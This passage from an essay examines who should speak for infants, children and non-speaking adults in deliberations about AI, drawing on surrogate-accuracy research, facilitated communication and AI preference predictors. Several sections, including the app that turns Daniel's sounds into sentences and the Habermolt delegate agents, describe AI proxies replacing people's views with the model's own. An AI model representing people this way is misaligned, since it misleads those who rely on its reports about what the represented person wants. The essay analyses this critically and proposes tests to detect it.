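A proxy also needs to know what question to answer, and that depends mostly on the person represented. Substituted judgement asks what the person would have decided. This makes sense for a woman with dementia who expressed opinions for decades, but it works badly for someone who has never had such opinions. McCarthy and Howard ask why the present values of Charlie, an autistic boy who speaks very little, should match those of an imagined person with full information and different abilities. For Daniel, substituted judgement would again mean asking what he would want if he were cured.

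A proxy for a baby, or for a child as young as Nora, should be told to act in the child's best interests and to report whatever the child has expressed. An instruction to consider only best interests can exclude the views of people who do have wishes. In *Doe v. District of Columbia* (2007), a US appeals court held that decisions about surgery for people who had never had legal capacity should be based on their best interests, not their known wishes. McCarthy and Howard point out that the patients had expressed clear wishes about the surgery.

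For an adult like Daniel, the proxy should give the best interpretation of his will and preferences. If nothing he does bears on the question, she should say so. She can then give her opinion about his interests, as long as she doesn't present it as his.

### Choosing the speaker

A parent usually knows the person best but may also have the most to gain from the decision. Nora's mother works nights, and a bear that tells Nora it loves her may be what gets Nora to sleep. Daniel's ageing parents may want a monitor in his bedroom because they fear what will happen to him after they die. Charlie's mother, Kristina Chew, sees a subtler danger, which is that people are tempted to replace her son's voice with their own because he is so hard to understand.

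The designer should ask parents to say what they gain from a product before they speak for anyone else. Nora's mother should first repeat Nora's words and then argue for Nora's best interests. Daniel's parents should cite only actions of his that suggest whether he would accept or reject the monitor. A parent should not be a 14-year-old's only proxy on whether a chatbot may keep secrets from parents.

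A professional, such as a paid advocate, has more distance from the person than a relative does. Khorasanee and Carter want the aide who helps a person make political choices to be someone other than that person's carer, whether the carer is a relative or paid staff. A carer has to protect the person, for example by stopping them from walking onto a busy road, but an aide has to help with a political choice even if it seems foolish. People may also hesitate to disagree with a carer they depend on every day.

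Who employs or pays a professional can influence what they say. A support worker may hesitate to criticise a monitoring system that saves the care home the cost of a night shift, and an advocate paid by the AI company may want another contract. An AI agent in this role takes on the biases of whoever briefed it and may also be biased towards the company that built it.

The designer should have an independent body pay the professional. The professional should follow the best interpretation of an adult's wishes, or a small child's best interests. Khorasanee and Carter also want the aide to keep notes and video that only the person, the aide and an inspector may see. Other aides could make spot checks, or several could work with the person separately and then vote on what the person would choose. They admit this is expensive. It would be easier to afford for a few dozen people in a deliberation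 than for every voter who needs an aide.

McCarthy and Howard are less keen on distance, since some people trust a supporter because she cares about them. Anyone who can show a preference between speakers should get the one they prefer. Dividing the work would be sensible for Daniel. His sister knows what his gestures mean, so she should give evidence, and someone who doesn't share her worries should argue from it.

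A self-advocate with a similar impairment may know what it's like when strangers talk about you as if you weren't there or staff enter your room without knocking, and may notice an insult that everyone else misses. But she may feel bound by her organisation's policy, and her needs may be quite different from Daniel's. In an account of Salkin's work, the Clayman Institute at Stanford adds that choosing representatives for their inside knowledge can imply that all members of a group are alike. It can also leave those representatives with the whole burden of explaining the group to others.

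The worst instruction to give a self-advocate is to say what she would want in Daniel's place, because she'll describe what she wants for herself. She should distinguish between her own experience, what other disabled people have told her, and what the record shows about Daniel. Only the record can support an interpretation of his wishes. She should also be paid and free to refuse.

An older child might speak for a younger one. A ten-year-old may remember being four better than her parents do, and she may realise that her little brother says yes to every question. She is less able to speak about new technology, because today's ten-year-olds were four in about 2020, before toys like Bear existed. She may also dismiss Bear as babyish in order to seem grown up, or give the answer she thinks the researcher wants.

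Nobody should ask an older child to decide what is in Nora's best interests, because adults owe Nora that judgement and a child shouldn't be responsible for it. The older child can say what a four-year-old would misunderstand and what the adults have forgotten, and an adult proxy can use this in arguing for Nora. The deliberation should also include the older child's own opinion of talking toys, under her own name.

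## Testing whether a proxy says what the person would say

Even a devoted and well-instructed proxy can be wrong about the person she speaks for, and the error goes unnoticed if that person can't object. Researchers have therefore tested proxies for people who can answer for themselves, by asking both the same questions and comparing their answers. Most of this evidence comes from medicine, where relatives often have to decide for patients who are unconscious or confused.

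### Relatives who predict medical choices

In the best-known estimate, surrogates (people who make medical decisions on a patient's behalf) correctly predicted which treatments the patient would want about 68% of the time. The estimate comes from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006), which reviewed 16 studies with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 pairs of answers. Each study described situations in which the patient could no longer decide, such as a coma after a stroke. The patient said which treatments they would want, and the surrogate separately predicted the answer.

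Surrogates whom the patients had chosen were no better than next of kin at predicting what the patients would want, and talking about treatment beforehand didn't make the predictions more accurate. Doctors did worse than relatives in several studies.

A later review on dementia, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024), found similar agreement, with a median of 71% and the middle half of the results between 64% and 75%. The full range was 33% to 100%, but both extremes come from one study of only 14 pairs. Its surrogates were always right if they had watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia, and right a third of the time if they had only heard a description. Some studies in the review found that surrogates did better after detailed conversations with the patient, so the earlier finding that talking doesn't help may be too pessimistic.

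Proxies tend to overrate their knowledge. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) asked 667 people over 50 in Switzerland about their partners' end-of-life wishes. More than 80% thought they knew these wishes rather well or very well, but the share of correct answers ranged from 35% to 81%, depending on the question. More confident people were right more often. On average, people matched their partner's exact answer on 5 of 11 questions about what mattered to the partner, but on nearly 9 they knew whether the partner considered the matter important, so a proxy may know what someone cares about without knowing how much.

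### What 68% is worth

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance. That is too harsh if chance means guessing by coin flip, which is right half the time on a yes-or-no question. But a coin flip is a low standard, because if 68% of patients would refuse a treatment, a stranger who always predicts refusal would also be right 68% of the time.

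Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of pairs who agree, and *p*ₑ is the share who would agree by chance, given how often each side says yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If both sides say yes half the time, 68% agreement gives a kappa of 0.36.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of 200 patient-surrogate pairs that shares its main title with the 2006 review, shows how much correcting for chance agreement can matter. Surrogates agreed with patients about stroke treatment 76.5% of the time, but kappa was at most 0.18 across the four questions, and −0.02 for one of them. The answers to the other three questions are enough to calculate how accurate someone would have been by always giving the patients' most common answer.

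| Choice offered to the patient | Surrogates right | Always giving the common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Procedure to remove the clot, or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Joining a standard clinical trial, or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |

In each case, assuming that every patient wanted what most patients wanted would have been more accurate than asking the relatives. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler had found something similar with a crude rule built from American opinion surveys. The rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. It was right in 78.5% of cases, compared with 78.4% for surrogates in the same scenarios, though these were probably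 easier to predict than average.

However, the only way to learn the common answer is to ask people. Nobody can do this for adults like Daniel from the earlier example, who has never spoken.

A proxy can also become less accurate because the person's answers change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review that found about 30% of patients change their preferences unpredictably, so even an excellent proxy could not always match what a patient says later.

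Other errors come from the proxies themselves. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people wanted to respect their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside, and that differences in attitudes to risk might explain some mistakes. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates paid more attention to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. A surrogate who does this may be following a best-interests instruction exactly and still fail a test of substituted judgement.

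### Feelings are harder to judge than facts

Parents and children agree more about the child's physical health than about the child's emotional and social life. In *Can Parents Rate Their Child's Health-Related Quality of Life?* (2001), Eiser and Morse reviewed 14 studies that compared parents' ratings with children's own. The correlations were above 0.5 for physical activity and symptoms but below 0.3 for emotional and social life, where parents' ratings accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in the children's.

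The direction of the error depends on the child. In a later review, Upton, Lawford and Eiser (2008) found that parents of healthy children tended to rate their child's quality of life higher than the child did, while parents of children with health conditions tended to rate it lower. White-Koning and colleagues (2007) compared ratings by 500 children aged 8 to 12 who had cerebral palsy with ratings by their parents. Parent and child gave clearly different ratings 64% of the time, and the parent's was usually lower. Parents under great stress were more likely to rate the child's quality of life too low. They were more likely to rate it too high if the child reported severe pain, perhaps because they had missed the pain.

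In a deliberation, a tired mother might ask for a robot companion because she thinks her son is lonelier than he is. Another mother might not ask for a robot that could notice pain.

The psychologist Robert Cummins reviewed the evidence on adults with intellectual disabilities in *Proxy Responding for Subjective Well-being* (2002) and concluded that other people's answers are not a valid substitute for a person's own account of how satisfied they are. A support worker can reliably report how often a man sees his friends, but not whether he enjoys it. Some studies of this group found that proxies rate satisfaction too high and others found that they rate it too low, so a designer can't correct the error by adding a few points to every proxy's rating.

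In one study in the dementia review by Clayton and colleagues, family carers of people with cognitive impairment were generally right about which values mattered to the person, but underestimated how much they mattered on 16 of 24 questions. In a procedure that counts strength of feeling, such as quadratic voting, carers like these would spend too few credits on the person's behalf.

### The dispute over disabled people's ratings

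Outsiders' guesses can be much less accurate than parents'. Gerhart and colleagues (1994) asked emergency doctors, nurses and technicians to imagine living with a severe spinal cord injury. Only 18% thought they would be glad to be alive, while 92% of people who had such an injury said they were. The sociologist Gary Albrecht and the anthropologist Patrick Devlieger called this gap the disability paradox. They interviewed 153 disabled people for their 1999 paper on it, and more than half of those with serious and persistent disabilities called their quality of life good or excellent.

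Some researchers think outsiders are mistaken. When people imagine being paralysed, they picture the loss and forget that they would still have breakfast with their family and laugh at the same jokes. Others doubt the high ratings, because someone who has been ill for years may call a day "good" by a standard that a healthy person would not use. The economist Amartya Sen also warned that people who have long had very little may learn to want little, so their contentment doesn't show that they are well off.

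To avoid relying on people's summaries of their whole lives, Riis and colleagues (2005) gave handheld computers to 49 kidney dialysis patients and 49 healthy people and prompted them to record their mood at random moments over a week. The patients were about as happy as the healthy participants, who had expected dialysis to make people much less happy. This supports the view that outsiders underestimate how happy patients are, although the patients may still have used the mood scale differently from the healthy participants.

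However, Smith and colleagues (2006) found a difference between two groups who had both lived with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen for waste. Patients whose colostomy had been reversed would have given up more years of life to avoid having one than patients who still had one. The former patients may have forgotten how well they coped, or the current patients may have played down the drawbacks.

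The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes points out that anyone who dismisses contented disabled people as merely resigned must have already decided that disability is bad. Her objection is convincing about whom to believe on how a life is going. But a man can be happy with his life and still want his care home to remove the microphone from his bedroom. If he rates his life highly, that is a reason to distrust a proxy who pities him, but it doesn't justify ignoring his request for change.

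### How helpers wrote other people's messages

Facilitated communication, in which a helper holds the typist's hand or arm, is the clearest warning about proxies because the helpers believed they weren't proxies. Rosemary Crossley developed the method in Melbourne in the 1970s, and Douglas Biklen, an education professor at Syracuse University, popularized it in the United States around 1990. People doctors had considered severely impaired appeared to write poems and pass school exams.

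In 1992 Betsy Wheaton, a 16-year-old girl in Maine, appeared to accuse her family of sexual abuse in messages typed this way, and the authorities removed her from her home. Howard Shane, a speech-language pathologist, then tested Betsy and her helper, Janyce Boynton, by showing each of them pictures the other couldn't see. When Betsy saw a key and Boynton saw a cup, the typed answer was "cup". Every answer matched what Boynton had seen. Boynton accepted the result, stopped using the method and later campaigned against it. The study by Wheeler and colleagues described earlier gave the same result with 12 other people.

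Helpers can spell out a message themselves without knowing it. Even small expectations can guide their hands, as on a Ouija board, and once the first letters suggest a word, they tend to finish it. Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow (2003) asked volunteers to rest their fingers on another person's and press "yes" or "no" according to the slight movements they felt. The volunteers answered easy questions correctly far more often than chance and gave part of the credit to the other person, who worked for the researchers and had never heard the questions.

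An AI system could make the same mistake on a larger scale. Suppose an app turns Daniel's sounds and glances into sentences. A language model can produce a plausible sentence from very little input, especially if it is also given the time of day and his file. When the app prints "I would like the speaker to be quieter, please", his sister may be delighted, but the app could have based the sentence entirely on his file.

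Researchers can adapt Shane's test by showing Daniel an object that neither the app nor anyone beside him knows about, then seeing whether the app names it. They can also feed the app recordings of another man's sounds. If the app's sentences remain just as sensible, they don't come from Daniel. If the app passes for "more" and "stop" but fails for opinions about privacy, only "more" and "stop" should be accepted in a deliberation. Even if the app fails, Daniel may still have something to say that nobody has yet found a way for him to express.

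### AI predictors for named patients

The crude rule of 2007 led to proposals for software that predicts what an unconscious patient would choose. Starke and colleagues' *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss adults to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The predictions were right up to 70.6% of the time and were more accurate than those of the participants' partners. But in Meier and colleagues' study of people from the same national survey, 63% wanted resuscitation, so predicting "yes" for everybody would have been right nearly as often.

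Predictors can also estimate political preferences, which are closer to AI values. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) trained six language models to predict which of two proposals from Brazilian presidential candidates a person would prefer. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models beat a rule that predicted people would prefer their own side's proposals. At least for adults who have stated some of their views, a predictor can estimate preferences better than a political label alone.

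Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, want to train a language model on one patient's writing and records, so that it relies less on what similar people want. They haven't yet completed and tested a prototype. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that if the patient's messages reveal a relevant preference, relatives should read the messages themselves, with the date and context that training removes. If the messages don't reveal one, Marchegiani argues, the model will fill the gap with what people in general say, but phrase it like the patient. Marchegiani suggests using AI to search the messages and quote the relevant ones word for word.

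This objection seems right for a deliberation, where other participants need to see the evidence. Direct quotation would suit the woman with dementia who guarded her privacy for decades, as long as the search also covers what she has said recently. The same search would find almost nothing from Daniel. Coverage is uneven even among people who leave records. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that medical records often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients.

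Relatives are open to patient preference predictors but want to keep control of the decision. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea, and the other five said they based their decisions on the patient's best interests anyway. According to *Patient preference predictors revisited*, no clinic had adopted a predictor 18 years after the first proposal.

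For children, Allen, Earp and Wilkinson (2025) suggest a more modest role for AI in *AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine*. They imagine Emily, an 11-year-old gymnast whose doctors recommend spinal surgery. Her father wants to go ahead, her mother would rather wait, and Emily goes quiet at appointments. At home she can ask a language model whether she will be able to carry her school bag, and it helps her write questions for the surgeon. It also explains the operation to her parents and records where the three disagree.

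The model doesn't predict Emily's choice, settle the dispute or judge whether she is mature enough to decide. A clinician has to review the conversations and remains responsible. Allen and colleagues worry that young children may treat the model as a friend, and that repeatedly asking a competent teenager to reconsider a refusal could amount to coercion. Before a deliberation, a designer could use a model in the same way to help a ten-year-old work out what she thinks, and then give the other participants her words.

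### Agents that people can correct

Habermolt, a public website launched in 2026, has AI agents deliberate on behalf of real people, who can correct them. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes. It joins discussions on its own when it judges that it has enough information, writes an opinion for the user and ranks proposed joint statements. The user can edit the notes, the opinion and the ranking at any time, and the website recalculates the result. The user also gets a weekly email about something the agent did that may misrepresent them.

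*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 8 of 91 users had ever revised an opinion. Even when a user corrected the notes, the agent's earlier contributions to other discussions did not change.

The agents could have been inaccurate despite the lack of corrections. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone resembled each other more than those written after an interview on the topic (0.745 against 0.649 on a measure where 1 means identical). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive. The pattern suggests that the model's own tendencies were replacing the users' views, although the comparison included only 33 opinions from topic interviews, and people may really agree.

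In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys suggest that people don't bother to check an agent when nothing depends on the result. They also accept that learning what someone would prefer is very different from having a mandate to act for them.

People who can't review what the agent said lack even this unused safeguard. Nora, the four-year-old with the talking bear, can't read her agent's opinion or compare a summary of it with what she meant. If she doesn't complain, the software will record the same silence as for a satisfied adult. Her mother could check the opinion instead, but her corrections would be another proxy's judgement, with the errors parents usually make.

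A ten-year-old might be able to check a proxy's opinion if someone read it aloud and used pictures. Since some children agree with whatever an adult reads out, the researcher could include a sentence the child never said, such as "I think robots should choose my friends", and see whether she objects. If she doesn't, her approval of the rest is weak evidence that it matches her views. The researcher should then tell her about the false sentence and remove it.

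### A test to run before relying on proxies

Earp and colleagues recommend testing any prediction method on people who can answer, and comparing relatives and software on the same questions. A designer who wants parents or AI agents to speak for children could do this with 100 ten-year-olds and a proxy for each.

The questions should cover what the child does (whether she tells the chatbot secrets), how she feels (whether she minds when it forgets her name) and what she thinks a company should do (whether the chatbot may tell her parents). The child answers separately from the proxy, with whatever help she needs. The proxy answers twice without knowing the child's answers, once as the child would and once giving the proxy's own views. Some children should answer again a few weeks later, as in the test of simulated participants.

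The designer can then compare each proxy's accuracy with that of three alternatives: the children's most common answer, the proxy's own opinion, and the answer given by another child's proxy. The second comparison shows whether the proxy is merely projecting. The third shows whether knowing the child helps, because if another child's mother is as accurate as the girl's own, knowing the girl has not made her mother more accurate.

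Suppose mothers correctly predict their children's answers to 85% of questions about what the children do, 70% about feelings and 60% about company policy, while always guessing the most common answer is right 65% of the time on policy. The designer should then use the mothers' answers as evidence about behaviour and feelings, but use what the children said about policy. With 100 pairs, a result of 70% on a single question could easily be nine points too high or too low, so small differences are weak evidence.

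The designer should publish these results separately for each kind of question before any proxy speaks for someone who can't be tested. The results should include the direction of the errors, because proxies who always overstate a child's fear of chatbots distort a deliberation more than proxies who err in both directions. They should also include the number of people who couldn't answer the questions, since the proxies will be speaking for those people.

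### Why the extension remains a guess

The people who can take the test are those who can also tell their proxies what they think. A mother learns much of what she knows about her ten-year-old from what the girl tells her. Daniel's sister has had to rely on his face and movements for forty years, which may have made her much better at reading them, or may have left her with a mistake that he could never correct. We can't tell which has happened from an error rate measured on people who speak.

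Waiting for the person to grow up doesn't solve the problem of testing a proxy either. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, consider using AI to predict what a sick child will later think of a medical decision. Their example draws on Hannah Jones, a British girl who refused a heart transplant, changed her mind, and was glad of it at 18. They point out that an adult may be glad of a decision she wouldn't have made herself, and that the decision may have shaped her opinion. For children who will never be able to decide for themselves, they think such predictions are probably inappropriate. No one could ever check the predictions, and no adult who can decide for themselves was ever in that group.

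Two partial checks are still possible. Daniel's sister can predict, for example, that he will leave the room when the home assistant talks, and someone else can record whether he does. If she is usually right, the other participants have good reason to trust her about noise, but not about what he thinks of data policy. Researchers can also write down a proxy's answers before a person starts using a speech device or picture system, then ask the person the same questions once they can answer. This second check is the closest anyone can come to testing a proxy for someone who couldn't answer, although people who learn to use such a system may differ from those who never do.

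Daniel may have views that nobody has discovered, but a newborn has no views on AI for a proxy to report accurately or inaccurately. Researchers can still study whether the proxy is right about what will comfort or harm the baby.

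## Letting other participants weigh their interests

A newborn has no views on AI but can still be hungry, frightened or in pain. If these interests count only when other participants weigh them, the baby depends on those participants to remember them. A designer who doesn't want to rely on the participants' goodwill has to give them a duty to consider the baby's interests before deliberation starts, and tell them what question to ask.

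### What a trustee could reject

Thomas Scanlon's moral theory offers such a question. In his view, an act is wrong if people seeking principles that everyone could accept could reasonably reject any principles that allowed it. Babies can't reject principles, so Scanlon imagines a trustee who asks what it would be reasonable to reject on their behalf. Every participant can ask the same question. Scanlon's trustee is only a thought experiment, whereas Brighouse and Fleurbaey's trustees would be real people with a job to do.

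Someone could also act as a trustee for a tomato plant, since some things are good for tomato plants. Scanlon therefore adds that the being must have a point of view, and that its good must be similar enough to ours for us to compare the two. A baby in pain meets both conditions, and so does a dog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism discusses the trustee as a way of protecting animals.

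Suppose a company sells a cot that rocks and talks to a crying baby. A permissive rule would let the cot continue for as long as the baby cries, while a strict rule would make it call an adult after two minutes. Under the permissive rule, the person worst off may be a sick baby whom nobody checks for hours. Under the strict rule, it may be a father who has to get up six times a night. The sick baby's burden is much heavier, so a trustee could reasonably reject the permissive rule. This is true even if thousands of parents would sleep slightly better under that rule, because Scanlon compares one person's burden with another's and doesn't add up small benefits.

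Scanlon relies on what he calls generic reasons, meaning what people in a given position generally have reason to want, so the participants don't need to know what a particular baby is like. This works well for newborns, who need much the same things, but less well for Daniel, the man who has never spoken, because few people would guess that he loves swimming and hates sudden noise.

Some philosophers find the appeal to a trustee too indirect. They say hurting a baby is wrong because the baby feels pain, not because an imaginary trustee would object. They are probably right about why it is wrong, but participants still need a way to compare the baby's pain with the father's lost sleep.

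Beaudry argues in *Disability and Contractual Expectations* that theories based on agreement give people with severe intellectual disabilities at best a second-hand status, which depends on their resemblance to people who can agree or on those people's affection. Beaudry thinks a community's duty to them is closer to that of a carer or a fiduciary (someone bound to act for another person's good). A designer can accept this and still have participants ask Scanlon's question, but they would ask it because they have a duty of care, whether or not anyone could have made an agreement with the baby.

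### Imagining the absent

In *Reflective Democracy*, Goodin (2003) suggests that millions of people who can't all talk to each other could deliberate by imagining themselves in other people's positions and asking, "What would they say about this proposal?" He calls this "democratic deliberation within". In *Dewey and Goodin on the Value of Monological Deliberation*, Ralston (2010) compares it to the philosopher John Dewey's idea that people make moral decisions by rehearsing possible actions in their heads.

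There is some evidence that private thought matters. In *When Does Deliberation Begin*, Goodin and Niemeyer studied an Australian citizens' jury on an environmental issue. The jurors' attitudes changed more while they were learning about the issue than during the formal discussion. This was only one jury, but the result suggests that participants should learn about babies' needs at the start, before they take sides.

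Goodin's question works poorly for a newborn, who would say nothing about any proposal. The trustee's question, what would be bad for the baby, works better. A review of four books on democracy and liberty objects that Goodin removes the most distinctive part of deliberation, which is people talking to each other. A ten-year-old who could have joined the conversation loses a great deal by this, though a newborn loses nothing.

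Cruz (2018), in *The Case for Democratic Patients*, doubts that imagination is enough. Adults favour their own children, so an orphan may have nobody who thinks of her first. Cruz points out that it was good for men to change their minds about women, but women's gains became secure only through institutions such as the right to vote. Cruz therefore wants a democracy to treat the interests of people who can't take part as evidence. A jury has to consider all the relevant evidence fairly, but it needn't reach the verdict that any one piece supports. Similarly, participants may decide against a baby's interest once they have considered it properly.

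### Why this form suits people without views

When a model plays a newborn, it invents every opinion it gives. A mother who speaks for her baby is more honest, but other participants may take her argument as the baby's position. Participants can instead read that newborns need an adult to feed them, hold them and notice when they are ill, which avoids attributing an opinion to a baby.

Researchers can also test claims about a person's interests when that person has no view to consult. Until the 1980s, many surgeons operated on newborns with little or no pain relief, partly because they believed that babies hardly felt pain. In 1987 Anand, Sippell and Aynsley-Green published a trial on premature babies having heart surgery. Babies who received a strong painkiller had weaker stress reactions and fewer complications than babies who didn't, so doctors could learn that they had been wrong without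 the babies telling them.

Letting other participants weigh their interests is also the most honest choice for people labelled as having radical cognitive limitation, as long as nobody treats that label as certain. The record should show that no one has yet found a view the person holds. If a carer later notices that the person consistently turns away from one voice and towards another, the participants should have to consider that preference too.

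### A written statement of interests

If participants only promise to keep babies in mind, nobody can tell whether they did. The designer should give participants a written statement of interests, which lists what is good or bad for the people concerned. Here is how a short statement for newborns might apply to the talking cot.

| Interest | What the statement says | What participants must answer |
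|---|---|---|
| Care | Newborns depend on adults to notice hunger, cold and illness | Who comes if the cot can't stop the crying? |
| Attachment | Babies form bonds with the people who regularly respond to them | Will the cot respond in place of a parent, or only until one arrives? |
| Play | Babies learn from faces, voices and things they can touch | Will it soothe a baby who is awake and wants company? |
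| Freedom from pain | Crying may be the only sign of pain that an adult notices | Could the rocking hide that sign? |
| Room to develop | Babies will grow up to have opinions of their own | Can the child later delete the recordings? |

Each entry should include its evidence, how strong that evidence is, and which babies differ, such as those who are deaf or were born early. Adults with radical cognitive limitation need a separate statement. They may share a newborn's interest in comfort and familiar people, but a forty-year-old has an adult body and a history, and may be grieving for a parent.

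The company that sells the cot shouldn't write the statement. An independent body could appoint a children's nurse, a developmental psychologist and several parents, including one whose child is disabled, to write it. For adults, it could appoint relatives, carers, a doctor and a self-advocate. Cruz argues that such an institution must be able to propose policies as well as react to them. The drafters should therefore be able to add questions to the agenda, such as whether cots may record babies at all.

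Respected experts can be wrong, as the history of surgery on newborns shows. Anyone, including a night nurse or a teenager with a baby brother, should be able to challenge an entry by submitting evidence. The drafters should have to reply in writing by a fixed date. If the challenger isn't satisfied, a reviewer who didn't help write the statement should decide whether to change the entry. Earlier versions should stay public so people can see what changed and why.

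### A duty to answer before deciding

A designer could copy the child rights impact assessment, which governments already use to predict how a proposed law, policy or budget will affect children. In its general comment No. 14 (2013), the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child asked governments to start these assessments as early as possible, publish them, and use them to recommend changes and alternatives. In 2021 it asked states to require businesses to carry out and publish such assessments of their digital products.

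For the cot, the participants would first list the babies it affects, including those whose parents are ill or can't afford a night nurse. They would then check at least two rules against each entry in the statement and say who would be worst off under each rule. If they still chose a rule that harmed an interest, they would have to explain why no milder rule would work. Someone would check a year later whether their prediction was right.

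An assessment achieves little if officials write it after they have decided. Someone must also be able to enforce the duty. In 2020 England's education secretary relaxed legal protections for children in care because of the pandemic, after consulting councils and care providers but not the Children's Commissioner. A children's charity went to court, and the Court of Appeal ruled that he had acted unlawfully. A simulated deliberation needs a similar check, such as a reviewer who can send back a decision that doesn't address the statement.

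The designer can also rerun the deliberation without the entry on pain, or with a false one in its place. If the participants choose the same rule for the same reasons, they probably ignored the entry. If they choose the same rule for different reasons, they may have considered the entry and found other things more important.

### The Empty Chair experiment

Participants can also forget about people who aren't in the room. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tested a tool meant to remind them of those people. At an earlier student assembly, participants had struggled to play the characters they were given, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-4o, create and voice the characters instead. They tested this with 19 undergraduates at a three-day assembly on making their campus more sustainable. The students had volunteered and were already very interested in the subject.

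The test lasted an hour. Groups of four or five students spent the first half drafting questions for a panel of experts while the tool transcribed their conversation. The tool then described three people whose perspectives were missing, often including a local business owner or a member of the university's maintenance staff. The students picked one, and the tool showed them what that person disagreed with and thought they had overlooked. It could also suggest a question for the panel.

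The students said the tool had helped them discuss missing perspectives, and one liked how a character's background made the problem feel like it belonged to "a sort of real person". Some groups later asked the panel how the university's policies would affect small businesses, much as the characters had suggested. The students also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them about sustainability. But they had taken part in other discussions that day, and there was no comparison group, so the tool may not have caused the change.

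The students were less impressed by the suggested questions and didn't use most of them. Some found them too general or too similar to their own. This may be partly because the model was instructed to keep its questions "relatively general". One student warned that the tool could stifle diverse voices by becoming a poor substitute for inviting real people. Fulay and Roy also worry that organisations will rely on it and make less effort to recruit participants. Fulay and Roy didn't ask any business owners or university staff whether the characters represented them well.

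In this form, the tool would be no use for newborns, because it gives every character a job, a level of education and a political leaning, then has them comment in the first person. But the student who gave the warning also suggested raising the missing points without presenting them as a person's views. A model could do this by comparing the transcript with the statement of interests and reminding the participants that nobody has said who comes when the cot can't stop the crying.

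### When adults read in their own wishes

A statement of interests can still contain what adults want for themselves. For example, an ambitious father may take a harmless-sounding phrase like "room to develop" to mean that his daughter should learn to read before she is two.

DeLoache and colleagues tested a similar hope in *Do Babies Learn From Baby Media?* (2010). Babies aged 12 to 18 months watched a popular educational DVD for four weeks and learned no more of its words than babies who had never seen it. Parents who liked the DVD tended to overestimate how much their child had learned. If such parents wrote the statement, they might list educational videos as something babies need.

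The drafters can reduce this risk by describing what happens to the baby and leaving out products and ambitions. Researchers can test the claim that "babies learn words from people who talk with them", but "babies deserve the best start in life" could justify almost anything. The drafters can also ask who else would gain from an entry. If a claimed interest also suits tired parents or the company, they should look for stronger evidence before including it. Evidence can't settle some disagreements, such as how much a quiet childhood matters compared with early success.

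### An AI tutor that watches its pupil

A more serious objection is that people who do have views, such as a child who can answer for themselves, lose their say when others weigh their interests for them. Cruz quotes the political theorist Ben Saunders, who says that ruling in people's interests "is not democracy, but guardianship". That fairly describes what newborns get, though nobody can offer them much more.

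Leo is eleven, and his school is considering an AI maths tutor that watches pupils through the laptop camera and tells the teacher when a child seems lost or upset. A statement of Leo's interests would probably support this, since he needs help with maths and adults who notice when he is unhappy. But Leo wants the camera off. He says he can't think while something is watching him, and that he would pretend to be busy so it would leave him alone.

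If the participants look only at interests, they will list Leo's objection as "privacy", decide that his education matters more, and report that they have considered everything, though nobody will have answered him. They will also miss that if pupils pretend to be busy, the camera won't show which ones are stuck. The school could try a few weeks with the camera on and a few with it off. If the tutor does no better with the camera on, Leo's interests and his view no longer conflict.

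Suppose the camera does help by finding children like Maya, who never asks for help and could fall behind for a whole term. Her burden without the camera might be heavier than Leo's with it. But the tutor could also notice Maya's difficulties from her answers, and the teacher could speak to each pupil once a week. If these methods work nearly as well, Leo can reasonably reject the camera, and he doesn't need a trustee to do it for him.

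Leo also says the tutor should never tell anyone what he types. The adults should overrule him only when a child writes that he is going to hurt himself, and they should tell pupils about this exception before the pupils start using the tutor. The record should quote Leo's objection, say that the participants decided against him, and give a reason that his teacher can explain to him.

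## Setting weights, with a worked example

Leo's objection to the camera got a written answer, but it didn't count as a vote. When a deliberation ends in a ballot, the designer has to decide how many votes a child like Leo gets, and whether anyone votes on behalf of people who can't vote themselves. Changing these rules can reverse the decision even if everyone's views stay the same.

### Equal votes and fractional votes

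The simplest rule gives one vote to everyone who can form a view on the question, so a ten-year-old counts as much as her teacher. Nobody has to measure anyone's maturity. The objection is that young children know less than adults and are easier to influence.

In *The Child as Democratic Citizen*, Rehfeld (2011) suggested fractional votes as a compromise. A 12-year-old would have a seventh of a vote and gain another seventh each year, reaching a full vote at 18. Young people would learn politics by taking part, and their mistakes would do limited harm. Random mistakes cancel out in a large vote, but Rehfeld worried that children tend to make the same mistakes.

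In *What's So Funny about Voting Rights for Children?*, Weinstock (2021) argues for giving children full rather than fractional votes. If votes should grow with ability, Weinstock argues, they should also shrink as ability declines, so people with dementia would gradually lose theirs. Weinstock also doubts that a 12-year-old has only a seventh of the typical adult voter's competence, since many adults choose candidates for their likeability. Small fractions also give parties and schools little reason to take children seriously. Canada had about 400,000 12-year-olds in 2019, and a seventh of a vote each would give them fewer than 60,000 votes in total.

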